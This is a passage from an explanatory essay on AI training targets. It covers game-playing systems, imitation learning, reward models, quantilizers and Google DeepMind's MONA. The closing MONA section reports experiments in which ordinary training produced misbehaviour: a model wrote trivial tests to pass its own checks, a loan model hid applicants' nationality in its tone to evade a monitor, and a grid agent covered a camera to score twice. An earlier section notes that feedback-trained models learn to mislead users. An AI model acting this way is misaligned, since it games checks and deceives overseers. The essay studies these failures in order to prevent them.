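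In January 2019 MaNa beat a version that had to use a camera, by exploiting its poor handling of its units. That version had trained for only half as long, so the loss does not show how much the camera mattered. DeepMind then worked with professionals on stricter conditions for an anonymous test on the game's public server:

- AlphaStar had to use a camera, and moving it counted as an action.
- It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds.
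- It had a delay of about 0.11 seconds between seeing and acting. It also chose in advance when to look next, on average 0.37 seconds later, so it could be late to notice a surprise.

Under these limits AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players with all three races. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* points out that it still could not beat the very best. TLO, who had helped to set the limits, said that AlphaStar "doesn't feel superhuman" and called the games very fair. DeepMind, which had an interest in publicizing his verdict, quoted it in its announcement *AlphaStar* (2019).

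The limits did not make the contest exactly equal. The game could count one AlphaStar action as up to three, so the cap theoretically allowed bursts of up to 792 counted actions per minute, although Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar's actual peaks were substantially lower than people's. They were surprised to find that loosening the cap during training made AlphaStar weaker, possibly because it refined small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies.

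### Simple strategies that beat a superhuman Go program

Opponents in the anonymous test did not know they were facing AlphaStar, so they could not study it for weaknesses, which is an important part of real competition. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained an attacker solely to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could check what that copy would do in any position but had no access to its weights.

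The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo searched 10 million positions, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

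Yet the attacker plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned its strategy by studying its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. People have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way.

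KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original attacker almost completely, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three repairs, training new attackers against each:

| Repair | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
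|---|---|---|
| More training on ring positions (KataGo, December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with newly found attacks added (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The other attacks in the table were variations on the ring. The repairs helped, since attackers generally needed more training and won less often when the program searched deeply. But none made a program as hard to fool as a person, who can learn the defence from a short explanation. The newest network Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, so their results do not show how well later versions resist.

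Both teams suspect that self-play caused the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent who builds such a ring, and so never learns to judge one. Adding human games would probably not have helped much, because people rarely play these positions either. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used the trick in the years that professionals and amateurs had been practising with KataGo. A person can handle an unfamiliar ring by counting the empty points around it, a rule that works for any shape. AlphaStar's designers used a remedy that is more promising than adding human games, training it against "exploiters", programs meant to find its flaws. Tseng and colleagues suggest related methods for Go but did not test them.

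A system can therefore be superhuman on average and still perform below human level in its worst case. If one opponent in a hundred used the attack and KataGo beat everyone else, it would still win 99% of its games. Ratings also obscure the problem, because they are based on the assumption that a player who beats stronger opponents will also beat weaker ones. Here the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker.

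The test is realistic in one respect, because companies usually release fixed systems that anyone can probe repeatedly. Critics could still call it unfair, since the attacker practises against a frozen opponent, while a person who lost this way would soon change tactics. The weakness matters more when someone has a reason to look for it, so a bank could not ignore a similar flaw in its trading program the way a Go teacher can ignore this one.

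### What people learned from the machines

Professionals began studying with Go programs soon after AlphaGo's victory. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021. Players made better decisions and tried more new moves after superhuman programs arrived. The new moves contributed more to the quality of play than familiar ones did, and memorising the programs' sequences could not fully explain the improvement, according to Scientific American.

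The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that the quality of moves was fairly stable until a strong free program appeared in 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in under two years, with younger players gaining most. The review also reports a natural experiment: Korean players who had no access to the program during military service did not improve significantly, while their peers did, which makes it more likely that the program caused the gain. The measure is slightly circular, because it uses a program to judge whether people have come to play more as programs recommend, but these programs do beat everyone in ordinary play.

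In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the outcomes in different parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This kind of complexity began rising around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. AlphaGo may have sped up the trend, but it came too late to have started it. People still made more errors as fights accumulated in the middle of the game, whereas the programs' error rates stayed low.

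Learning from a program is harder when its ideas have never been put into words. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess as well as Go. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from its network that appeared to go beyond existing chess knowledge. They showed four top grandmasters positions illustrating these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. Four players are too few to show how much grandmasters in general would gain, and solving selected positions is easier than using an idea in a tournament. Still, the result suggests that a policy people could learn can seem alien because nobody has explained it yet.

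## Games with human partners: why the strongest strategy can fail

AlphaZero could win at chess and Go without accounting for how people play, because the other player was always an opponent. When the other player is a partner, the same kind of self-play training can produce a program that works very well with copies of itself but badly with anyone else.

### Rivals and partners

A two-player game is *zero-sum* if one side's gain is always the other's loss. A fair game of this kind has a safe strategy, which on average does not lose whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, it is to pick each option at random a third of the time. Self-play pushes a program towards the safe strategy, because its copy profits from any weakness until training removes it. As Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning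 and Planning*, self-play could in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power. (Real training stops well short of that, which is how KataGo kept its weakness for rings of stones.)

A program does better when an opponent makes mistakes but worse when a partner does. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two tiny games. In the competitive game, the program picks a move that earns 3 points against best play and 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it picks a move that earns 8 points if the person responds well and 1 if they don't.

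A partner who makes no mistakes can still follow a different convention. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one without talking, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A program trained with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine, since the two can agree on it and score the full point. But separately trained programs often settle on different levers, so two match about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. Both would do better with the 0.9 lever, which stands out because it is the only one with a different value.

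### Hanabi: hints that only a copy understands

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Two players build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They use a limited supply of hints to tell each other which cards are a certain colour or number, and three wrong plays end the game. Good players therefore give hints an agreed meaning beyond the literal one.

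Hu and Lerer's team trained Hanabi bots by ordinary self-play. The bots averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another. In one mismatched pair, a bot hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

The researchers' remedy, *other-play*, shuffles the colours separately for each copy during training, so that the copies can't rely on a secret meaning attached to one colour. They then had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an other-play bot and one with a leading self-play bot. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot, and the other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 deals. The same self-play bot had scored 20.99 with separately trained bots of its own design, so doing well with unfamiliar bots did not guarantee doing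 well with people.

### Overcooked: waiting at the wrong pot

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and deliver it, as many times as they can before time runs out. The researchers trained some agents with copies of themselves or with other agents. They trained another agent with a model that had learned to imitate human players from about 16 recorded games per kitchen.

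Sixty people recruited online then played in five kitchen layouts, each person with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the human imitation scored higher than the others in three layouts and about as high as the best of them in the other two. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. While the person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for them to bring soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it usually moved in only one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

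The advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) only after the researchers removed 41 games, many of them with participants who mostly got in the agent's way. With those games included, it just missed significance (p = 0.06). The advantage was also smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people worked out how to deal with a stubborn partner, which their simulated humans could not do.

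### Diplomacy: strong in the wrong company

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another player's unit, but only if the supporting order exactly matches the ally's move. The seven scores add up to 100%, so the game is zero-sum overall, but players rarely do well without allies.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy without messages, using self-play and no human data. They first tried a two-player variant, in which alliances are impossible. DORA beat top human players in this variant, averaging 87% over 26 games, or 78% after an adjustment for luck.

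They then trained DORA on the seven-player game and tested it against SearchBot, which builds on imitation of human games. In each test, one agent faced six copies of another, so an equal share would be 14.3%.

| One player | Six opponents | The one player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second, separately trained DORA | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |

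DORA did slightly worse than average among human-like players, and a human-like player did terribly among DORAs. If DORA were simply weak, SearchBot should have done better among them. The last two rows are the best evidence that conventions were to blame, because the two DORAs had the same training method and differed only in their random starting points. (Self-play had already produced superhuman poker programs for six players, but poker offers few chances to cooperate.)

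### Rewarding results while staying close to human play

A designer could avoid private conventions by training the system to imitate people, but it would also copy their errors. The usual compromise is to reward results and subtract a KL penalty for departing from human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses this method to plan moves in Diplomacy.

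Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that a person would choose action $a$, as estimated by an imitation learner, and let $Q(a)$ be the action's expected value. The system looks for the probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The first sum is the expected value. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when $\pi$ equals $\tau$ and grows as they separate. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of being unlike people. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing, so $Q(a) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$ has to be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

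$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}.$$

Each action keeps its human probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its value, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1. Suppose people choose among three actions as follows:

| Action | Human probability | Value | λ = 1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 70% | 1.0 | 64.7% | 45.3% | 0.3% |
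| Less common | 29% | 1.2 | 32.8% | 36.6% | 1.0% |
| Rare | 1% | 2.0 | 2.5% | 18.1% | 98.7% |

The rare action starts out 70 times less likely than the common one. Its extra value of 1 multiplies its relative odds by $e^{1/\lambda}$, which is 2.7 when $\lambda$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. The system therefore needs a very large gain to take an unusual action when $\lambda$ is high, but only a moderate gain when it is low. If an action's human probability is exactly zero, the system never takes it, whatever its value, so the penalty can still act as a ceiling on what the system may try.

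The formula cannot repair a wrong value. If the rare action is worth 2.0 only when the partner understands it, and people would not, then its value with people is lower than 2.0. The system therefore has to calculate values with realistic partners. Diplodocus, a successor to DORA that Bakhtin and colleagues described in 2022, does this by applying the formula to all seven players:

1. It lists up to 30 plausible actions for each player.
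2. It simulates the turn many times. Each time, it gives every player a $\lambda$ drawn from a range, so that some stay close to human habits and others mostly pursue their own score.
3. It updates the value of each action according to what the others did, and recalculates everyone's probabilities.
4. It chooses its own action with a very low $\lambda$, so it is free to depart from human play when that pays.

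Diplodocus thus expects others to behave like humans without having to do so itself. It was trained by self-play using the same procedure, with the human model kept fixed throughout. Training first on human games and then by self-play alone works less well, because self-play drifts away from human conventions. In a mixed population of bots, an agent trained this way scored 15%, while two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

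### Results with people

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 Diplomacy games without messages, each with one agent and six people. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people.

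Another agent in the tournament, which trained against imitations of human players but had no penalty, averaged 23%. Most of the improvement over DORA therefore seems to have come from practising with human-like players, and the penalty may have added a few points.

Results in Hanabi are similar. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained two agents using about 240,000 online games, one with a KL penalty and one without. Fifty-six people each played one game with each agent and one with a human expert, without knowing who their partner was. A team that lost all its lives scored zero, a stricter rule than in the board game club.

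| Players | With a human expert | With the unpenalised agent | With the penalised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners (17) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Experts (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| All 56 (including two newcomers) | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

The agents were better partners for strangers than the human experts, although the standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points in the bottom row mean that lead could be partly due to chance. The difference between the two agents was well within what chance could produce. In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents and averaged 22.2 points with the penalised agent and 21.2 with the other (p = 0.097), which is at best weak evidence that the penalty helps.

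Experts did far better with each other than with either agent. They follow a few well-known sets of conventions and mostly play on websites other than the one the training games came from. "Human play" in the formula always means the play of particular people, so an agent can be a good partner for one community and a mediocre one for another.

### Cicero: adding conversation

In full Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn, and nobody has to keep a promise. Self-play is least useful here, because two copies of a program that invent a language together have no reason to arrive at English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, a program Meta built in 2022 that combines a language model with the planning method above. An imitation learner first predicts each player's action from the board and the conversation. The planner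 adjusts these predictions to account for what would benefit each player, so it doesn't assume that every promise will be kept, and then picks Cicero's action. The language model writes messages that fit the plan, and filters remove nonsense, contradictions and messages likely to lower Cicero's score.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who were not told that a program was in their game. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game and came second among the 19 who played at least five. Its average score was 25.8%, about 80% above an equal share among seven players (14.3%). The researchers emphasise that it scored more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%, but the equal share is a fairer comparison, because when one of seven players takes 25.8%, the other six must average 12.4%.

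Cicero won at this level without negotiating as well as people do. It sometimes contradicted its plans and did not account for how a message might affect a relationship over later turns. The five-minute negotiation periods may have hidden these faults, because people in a hurry make similar mistakes. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero wins most games but concludes that it has not mastered communication and persuasion.

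### Maia: predicting the human move

All these methods need a model of what people do. One of the most developed is Maia, a chess model that matches human moves far more often than a weakened Stockfish does. The original Maia was a set of networks, one for each band of player ratings. Jacob and colleagues measured 51.1% accuracy for the network that imitates players rated 1100 and 53.2% for the one rated 1900.

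A model can predict human moves well and still play at the wrong strength. The weakest version of Maia seems to play better than the people it imitates, because their individual blunders average out. The strongest version is hundreds of rating points weaker than the people it imitates, except in very fast games, probably because strong players calculate ahead and Maia does not. Jacob and colleagues added a short search that stayed close to Maia's predictions. This raised its accuracy at predicting the moves of 1900-rated players from 53.2% to 54.3% and also made it play better. So a system can become both stronger and more human-like, at least while it plays worse than the people it copies.

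Maia is useful because it makes mistakes like a human player's. It can serve as a practice opponent that makes plausible blunders, or show a tutoring program which mistakes to expect at a given level. Researchers also use it as a stand-in for a weak teammate. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) pairs the superhuman engine Leela with a version of Maia that plays like someone in roughly the 20th percentile. Later work adapts Maia to individual players. *Matilda* (2026) reports that about 20 of a person's games are enough for this, compared with at least 5,000 for an earlier method.

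*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with one network for all ratings. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced the newest version, Maia-3, in May. Its designers trained it on fast online games from January 2023 to July 2025, with every skill level equally represented. In November, *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) presented a model that takes account of the players' clocks and predicts moves more accurately than Maia-3, by 1.3 percentage points overall and by 4.9 when players are almost out of time. The second comparison is a little unfair because Maia-3's designers left out moves made under time pressure, but the new model also leads under Maia-3's own test conditions.

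### When human conventions are worth changing

Agents can sometimes learn to work with people without any human data. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) trained an Overcooked agent to cooperate with a varied set of other agents, and reported that it worked better with people than an agent that relied on human recordings. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested that practice in many different kitchens might make self-play agents more flexible. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) tested this idea and found that such agents could cooperate with people they had never played with.

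These results weaken the claim that self-play cannot produce good partners, though they come from small kitchen games without negotiation. Even with varied training, an agent can miss what a particular person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent of the 2021 type whose partner wanted to make tomato soup. The agent ignored this and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

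Staying close to human play has the opposite weakness, because human conventions can be inefficient. The online Hanabi games in Hu and Wu's data averaged 15.9 points, while self-play bots reach about 24 when paired with copies of themselves. Careless play explains some of that gap, but a penalty for departing from the average player's habits would still hold back an agent that had found a better system of hints. Experts average 23.1 when they play together, which shows that people can learn much better conventions than the usual ones.

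Whether an agent should introduce a new convention depends on how long the partnership will last. Suppose a pair scores 18 points a game with familiar hints. With a new system, they would score only 10 in each of the first ten games, while the person learned it, and 22 after that. The pair would lose 80 points while learning, then gain 4 a game, and come out ahead after 30 games in total. A regular partner might reasonably accept that. A driver meets most other road users only once, and mistakes on the road are more serious than lost points, so a car should follow the conventions people already use. Waymo uses the same reasoning when it defends assertive driving on the grounds that other road users expect it.

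## Choosing a training target

The Hanabi and Diplomacy agents differed mainly in their *training target*, meaning what their designers rewarded. Designers have much the same options outside games. For example, a shop might want a program to decide refund requests and have records of its staff's past decisions.

| Target | What the refund program learns | What limits it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
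| Copying people | To decide as the staff would | The staff's own skill | It repeats their shared mistakes and gets lost in unfamiliar cases |
| Pleasing human judges | To write decisions that a manager rates highly | What the manager notices | It learns to look right |
| Bounded departure from people | To pick the most profitable of the decisions staff commonly make | What staff sometimes do | It takes some of their harmful decisions more often than they do |
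| Measured results | To maximise next year's profit | How well profit reflects what the shop wants | It refuses customers who seem unlikely to complain |

### How a copy's errors build up

Copying seems the cautious choice, since each decision resembles one that a person made. Over a long task, though, small errors can add up faster than one would expect. Take a copy of a human driver that errs at one step in 1,000, on trips of 100 steps. If it recovers at once from every error, it gets 0.1 steps wrong per trip on average. But if an error carries it somewhere the recordings never went, such as the verge, it may get every remaining step wrong. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ and $H$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then about

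$$\frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2},$$

or 5 per trip. On a trip twice as long, the copy that recovers makes twice as many errors, while the one that cannot recover makes nearly four times as many. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calls this *error compounding* and attributes the squared term to the copy's "inability to get back on track".

One remedy is to show the copy how to recover from its mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a method in which the copy acts, the expert says what to do in the situations the copy reaches, and the copy trains on those answers too. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that asking the expert in this way doesn't help in the worst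 case, but that case is a task constructed to make errors compound.

The severity of the problem depends on the kind of action. Errors seem to compound fairly mildly when a system picks from a fixed list, as a chess program or a language model does. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) found that changing the measure of error used in training can by itself stop the problem from getting worse as tasks get longer. When actions vary continuously, as steering angles and motor forces do, errors can grow exponentially. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, an error of one centimetre becomes more than a metre after 50 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that exponential growth can occur with a broad class of learning methods, and that longer demonstrations do not prevent it.

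Changing how the system acts or how people record the data can still help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies one change of each kind. A robot can carry out a short sequence of actions instead of choosing a new action at every step, and demonstrators can explore beyond their usual path so the recordings include some recoveries.

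### How a copy can beat its teachers

Copying many people at once can also remove errors. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on Lichess games, using only players rated below a chosen level. The models learned to continue the written record of a game one character at a time, without access to a board or the rules. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

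Such a model gives each possible continuation a probability, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how strongly it favors the most probable ones. At a temperature of 1, it chooses each move about as often as the players did. Near zero, it nearly always chooses the most probable move. At that setting, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

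The explanation is a kind of majority vote. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest make six different mistakes, 10% each, a copy that plays in the same proportions finds the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most popular move finds it every time. But if the other 60% all make the same mistake, the second copy always makes that mistake. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model of this process, a copy at temperature 1 can never beat its best teacher, because its average result is the average of its teachers' results.

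Most of the gain came from avoiding blunders. Lowering the weakest model's temperature raised its share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest model failed because better players make less varied choices, so a vote among them has less to correct. In positions common enough to compare, choices did become less varied as the rating limit rose. The explanation is plausible, but three models are few to test it on. Maia showed a similar pattern. Its weakest version apparently played better than the people it copied, while its strongest version played worse.

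A model trained to imitate a group of people can therefore do, at best, roughly as well as the group's most popular choices, which may be much better than any one member's. The researchers caution that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### Waymo's test of copying and rewards

A vote needs voters, and few people have driven through any particular near-disaster. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study by Waymo and Google researchers, tested whether a simple reward could fill the gap. They cut more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second scenes, and used a program to estimate which scenes were most likely to end in a collision or near miss. They then trained four kinds of driver on the hardest tenth:

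- The plain copy learned to predict the recorded driver's actions.
- The practised copy also drove in simulation, and learned to keep its whole path close to a person's.
- The reward-only driver lost points for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road.
- The combined driver received the same reward, plus credit for making the recorded actions probable.

A scene counted as a failure if the driver hit something or left the road.

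| Driver | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the recorded driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copy | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Practised copy | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Combined | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined driver failed 38% less often than the practised copy. Across all scenes, the copy did slightly better, but the difference was within the variation between training runs. This pattern would be expected if rewards matter most where recordings are scarce. The reward-only driver swerved, accelerated abruptly and made poor progress, because its reward did not reflect how people drive.

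The combined driver was also safer partly because it covered less ground. Its reward did not include progress. When Lu and colleagues added a small bonus for progress, the driver got much further without becoming much less safe, but a large bonus made it worse.

The researchers sorted 40 failures of the combined driver and 40 of the practised copy by cause. In 15 of the combined driver's failures, a replayed vehicle hit it after it had left the recorded path, compared with six of the copy's. Real drivers might have braked, so the test probably understates how safe the combined driver was. But seven of its failures came from straying into another lane or merging badly, while none of the copy's did. The reward did not cover lanes, and imitation only partly made up for that.

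### What a reward model learns from its judges

Many tasks have no collisions to count. A developer can instead show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Training may need far more verdicts than people can give, so the developer trains a *reward model*, a network that predicts their preferences, and uses its scores as the reward. The usual method gives answers A and B scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ and adjusts them to fit

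$$P(\text{judges prefer } A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose a correct answer expresses some doubt and a wrong one sounds certain. If 70% of judges miss the error and prefer the wrong answer, the reward model learns to score it 0.85 higher, since $1/(1+e^{-0.85})$ is about 0.70. A system trained on that reward learns to sound certain, even though 30% of judges spotted the error. Adding more judges of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

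Training also makes rare errors common. Suppose 1% of a system's answers contain a flaw, and the reward model scores these answers above any sound one. A user who gets one answer at random sees the flaw 1% of the time. If the system writes 100 answers and returns the highest-scoring one, the user sees it 63% of the time. A reward model can therefore look accurate on ordinary answers and still be a poor training target.

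*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) explains that language models trained on human feedback can learn to tell users what they want to hear, because human ratings are an imperfect measure of what a designer wants. It also cites Wen and colleagues (2024), who reported that such training can teach a model to mislead people. This is worse than failing to improve, because the judges' approval becomes less informative as training goes on.

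As a partial remedy, Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that judges see a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it. Silver and Sutton similarly say that the person who has eaten the cake should judge the recipe. Judging by outcomes should help where the outcome reveals the flaw. Farquhar and colleagues prefer judgements made before the outcome, because a system rewarded for outcomes may learn to tamper with them.

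### Quantilizers

Another way to contain a faulty reward is to limit how often a system does anything that people rarely do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, describes its researcher Jessica Taylor's version of this idea in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A *quantilizer* works as follows:

1. It estimates how often people would take each possible action.
2. It ranks the actions by the reward the designer has specified.
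3. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until together they make up a fraction $q$ of what people do.
4. It picks one of these at random, in the proportions in which people choose them.

Let $D(a)$ be the probability that a person takes action $a$. The probabilities of the actions it keeps add up to $q$, so the quantilizer has to divide each by $q$ to make them add up to 1. It drops all the others. Its own probability of taking any action is therefore

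$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

With $q = 0.1$, an action that people take once in 10,000 cases has a probability of at most $0.0001/0.1$, or once in 1,000. The same step bounds the damage. If $c(a)$ is some harm that the reward ignores, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

If the shop's staff cause an average of £2 of unnoticed harm per decision, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ causes at most £20 on average, however badly the shop wrote the reward. In the example above, it would return a flawed answer 10% of the time instead of 63%.

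The KL penalty used in Diplomacy does not give this guarantee, because a large enough reward can make the system favour an action however rarely people choose it. If people choose an action once in 10,000 times, but it seems to be worth 1 point more than everything else, a system with a penalty weight λ of 0.1 would choose it about 69% of the time. If the reward is right, this is an advantage over a quantilizer, which would miss most of the gain.

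### When the quantilizer's bound is worthless

The guarantee says only that the system's average harm is at most $1/q$ times people's. Several things can make that useless:

- **The rare action may be a disaster.** If staff empty the shop's bank account once in 10,000 decisions, once in 1,000 is no comfort. With $q$ at 0.0001, the bound would allow it every time.
- **The system may make many decisions.** If it quantilizes each of ten decisions at $q = 0.1$, it can make a particular sequence up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as people would. A designer can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans, but then needs to know how often people follow each plan.
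- **People's choices may hide benefits as well as harms.** Suppose half of human decisions bring an unseen gain of £1,000 and half an unseen loss of £1,000. The average harm is zero, yet the tenth with the best visible scores could consist entirely of losses.
- **The estimate of human behaviour may be wrong.** The bound applies to how often people really take an action, while the system has only recordings. The top 1% of 380 recordings is about four of them.

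*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out which strategy has the best guarantee, depending on how good or bad hidden effects can be. A quantilizer does best when hidden effects can be arbitrarily bad but only slightly good. If hidden harm is limited and hidden benefits are not, either copying or maximising the reward is better, depending on the numbers. If both are unlimited, only copying has any guarantee. The essay *when to use quantilization* argues that an AI system acting freely is in this last situation, because its actions could have complex effects far into the future. On that view, quantilizers suit narrower tasks at best.

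Carey also tested the idea on three games with deliberately poor rewards. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forwards, although the aim was to move. Reinforcement learning exploited the reward in all three games and did worse than quantilizers. One quantilizer clearly beat plain copying at hopping, but copying did somewhat better in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization "outperforms baselines", but this is true of only some of the comparisons.

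### MONA: rewarding steps a supervisor can endorse

A quantilizer stays near what people do. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a method from Google DeepMind, can in principle go further beyond human practice because it stays near actions whose purpose a supervisor can understand.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with all the reward that follows. That is how a program learns to plan, and also how it learns to prepare a trick several steps ahead. At step $t$ it tries to maximise

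$$r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

whereas MONA maximises only

$$r_t + A_t,$$

where $A_t$ is the supervisor's judgement, before seeing what happens, of how useful the step will be later. A step that prepares a trick earns nothing from the trick's success. It pays only if the supervisor already thinks it is a good idea. The supervisor need not be able to devise the whole plan, because judging a plan is usually easier than thinking of one.

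Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small settings, giving both the same rewards.

In the coding test, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the task. Under ordinary training, the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that did little more than pass them. It scored high on its own tests and poorly on a separate, thorough set. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but better on the thorough set.

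In the loan test, a model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model never set off the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the information in its tone. It wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio" for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but warned that the margin needed "careful consideration" for an otherwise identical English applicant. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's score collapsed and the MONA model's barely changed.

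In the remaining test, a program had to push one of two blocks into a hole on a simple grid. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. With a long enough planning horizon, the program given ordinary training learned to cover the camera with one block so that it could score with both. The program trained with MONA pushed in one block and stopped.

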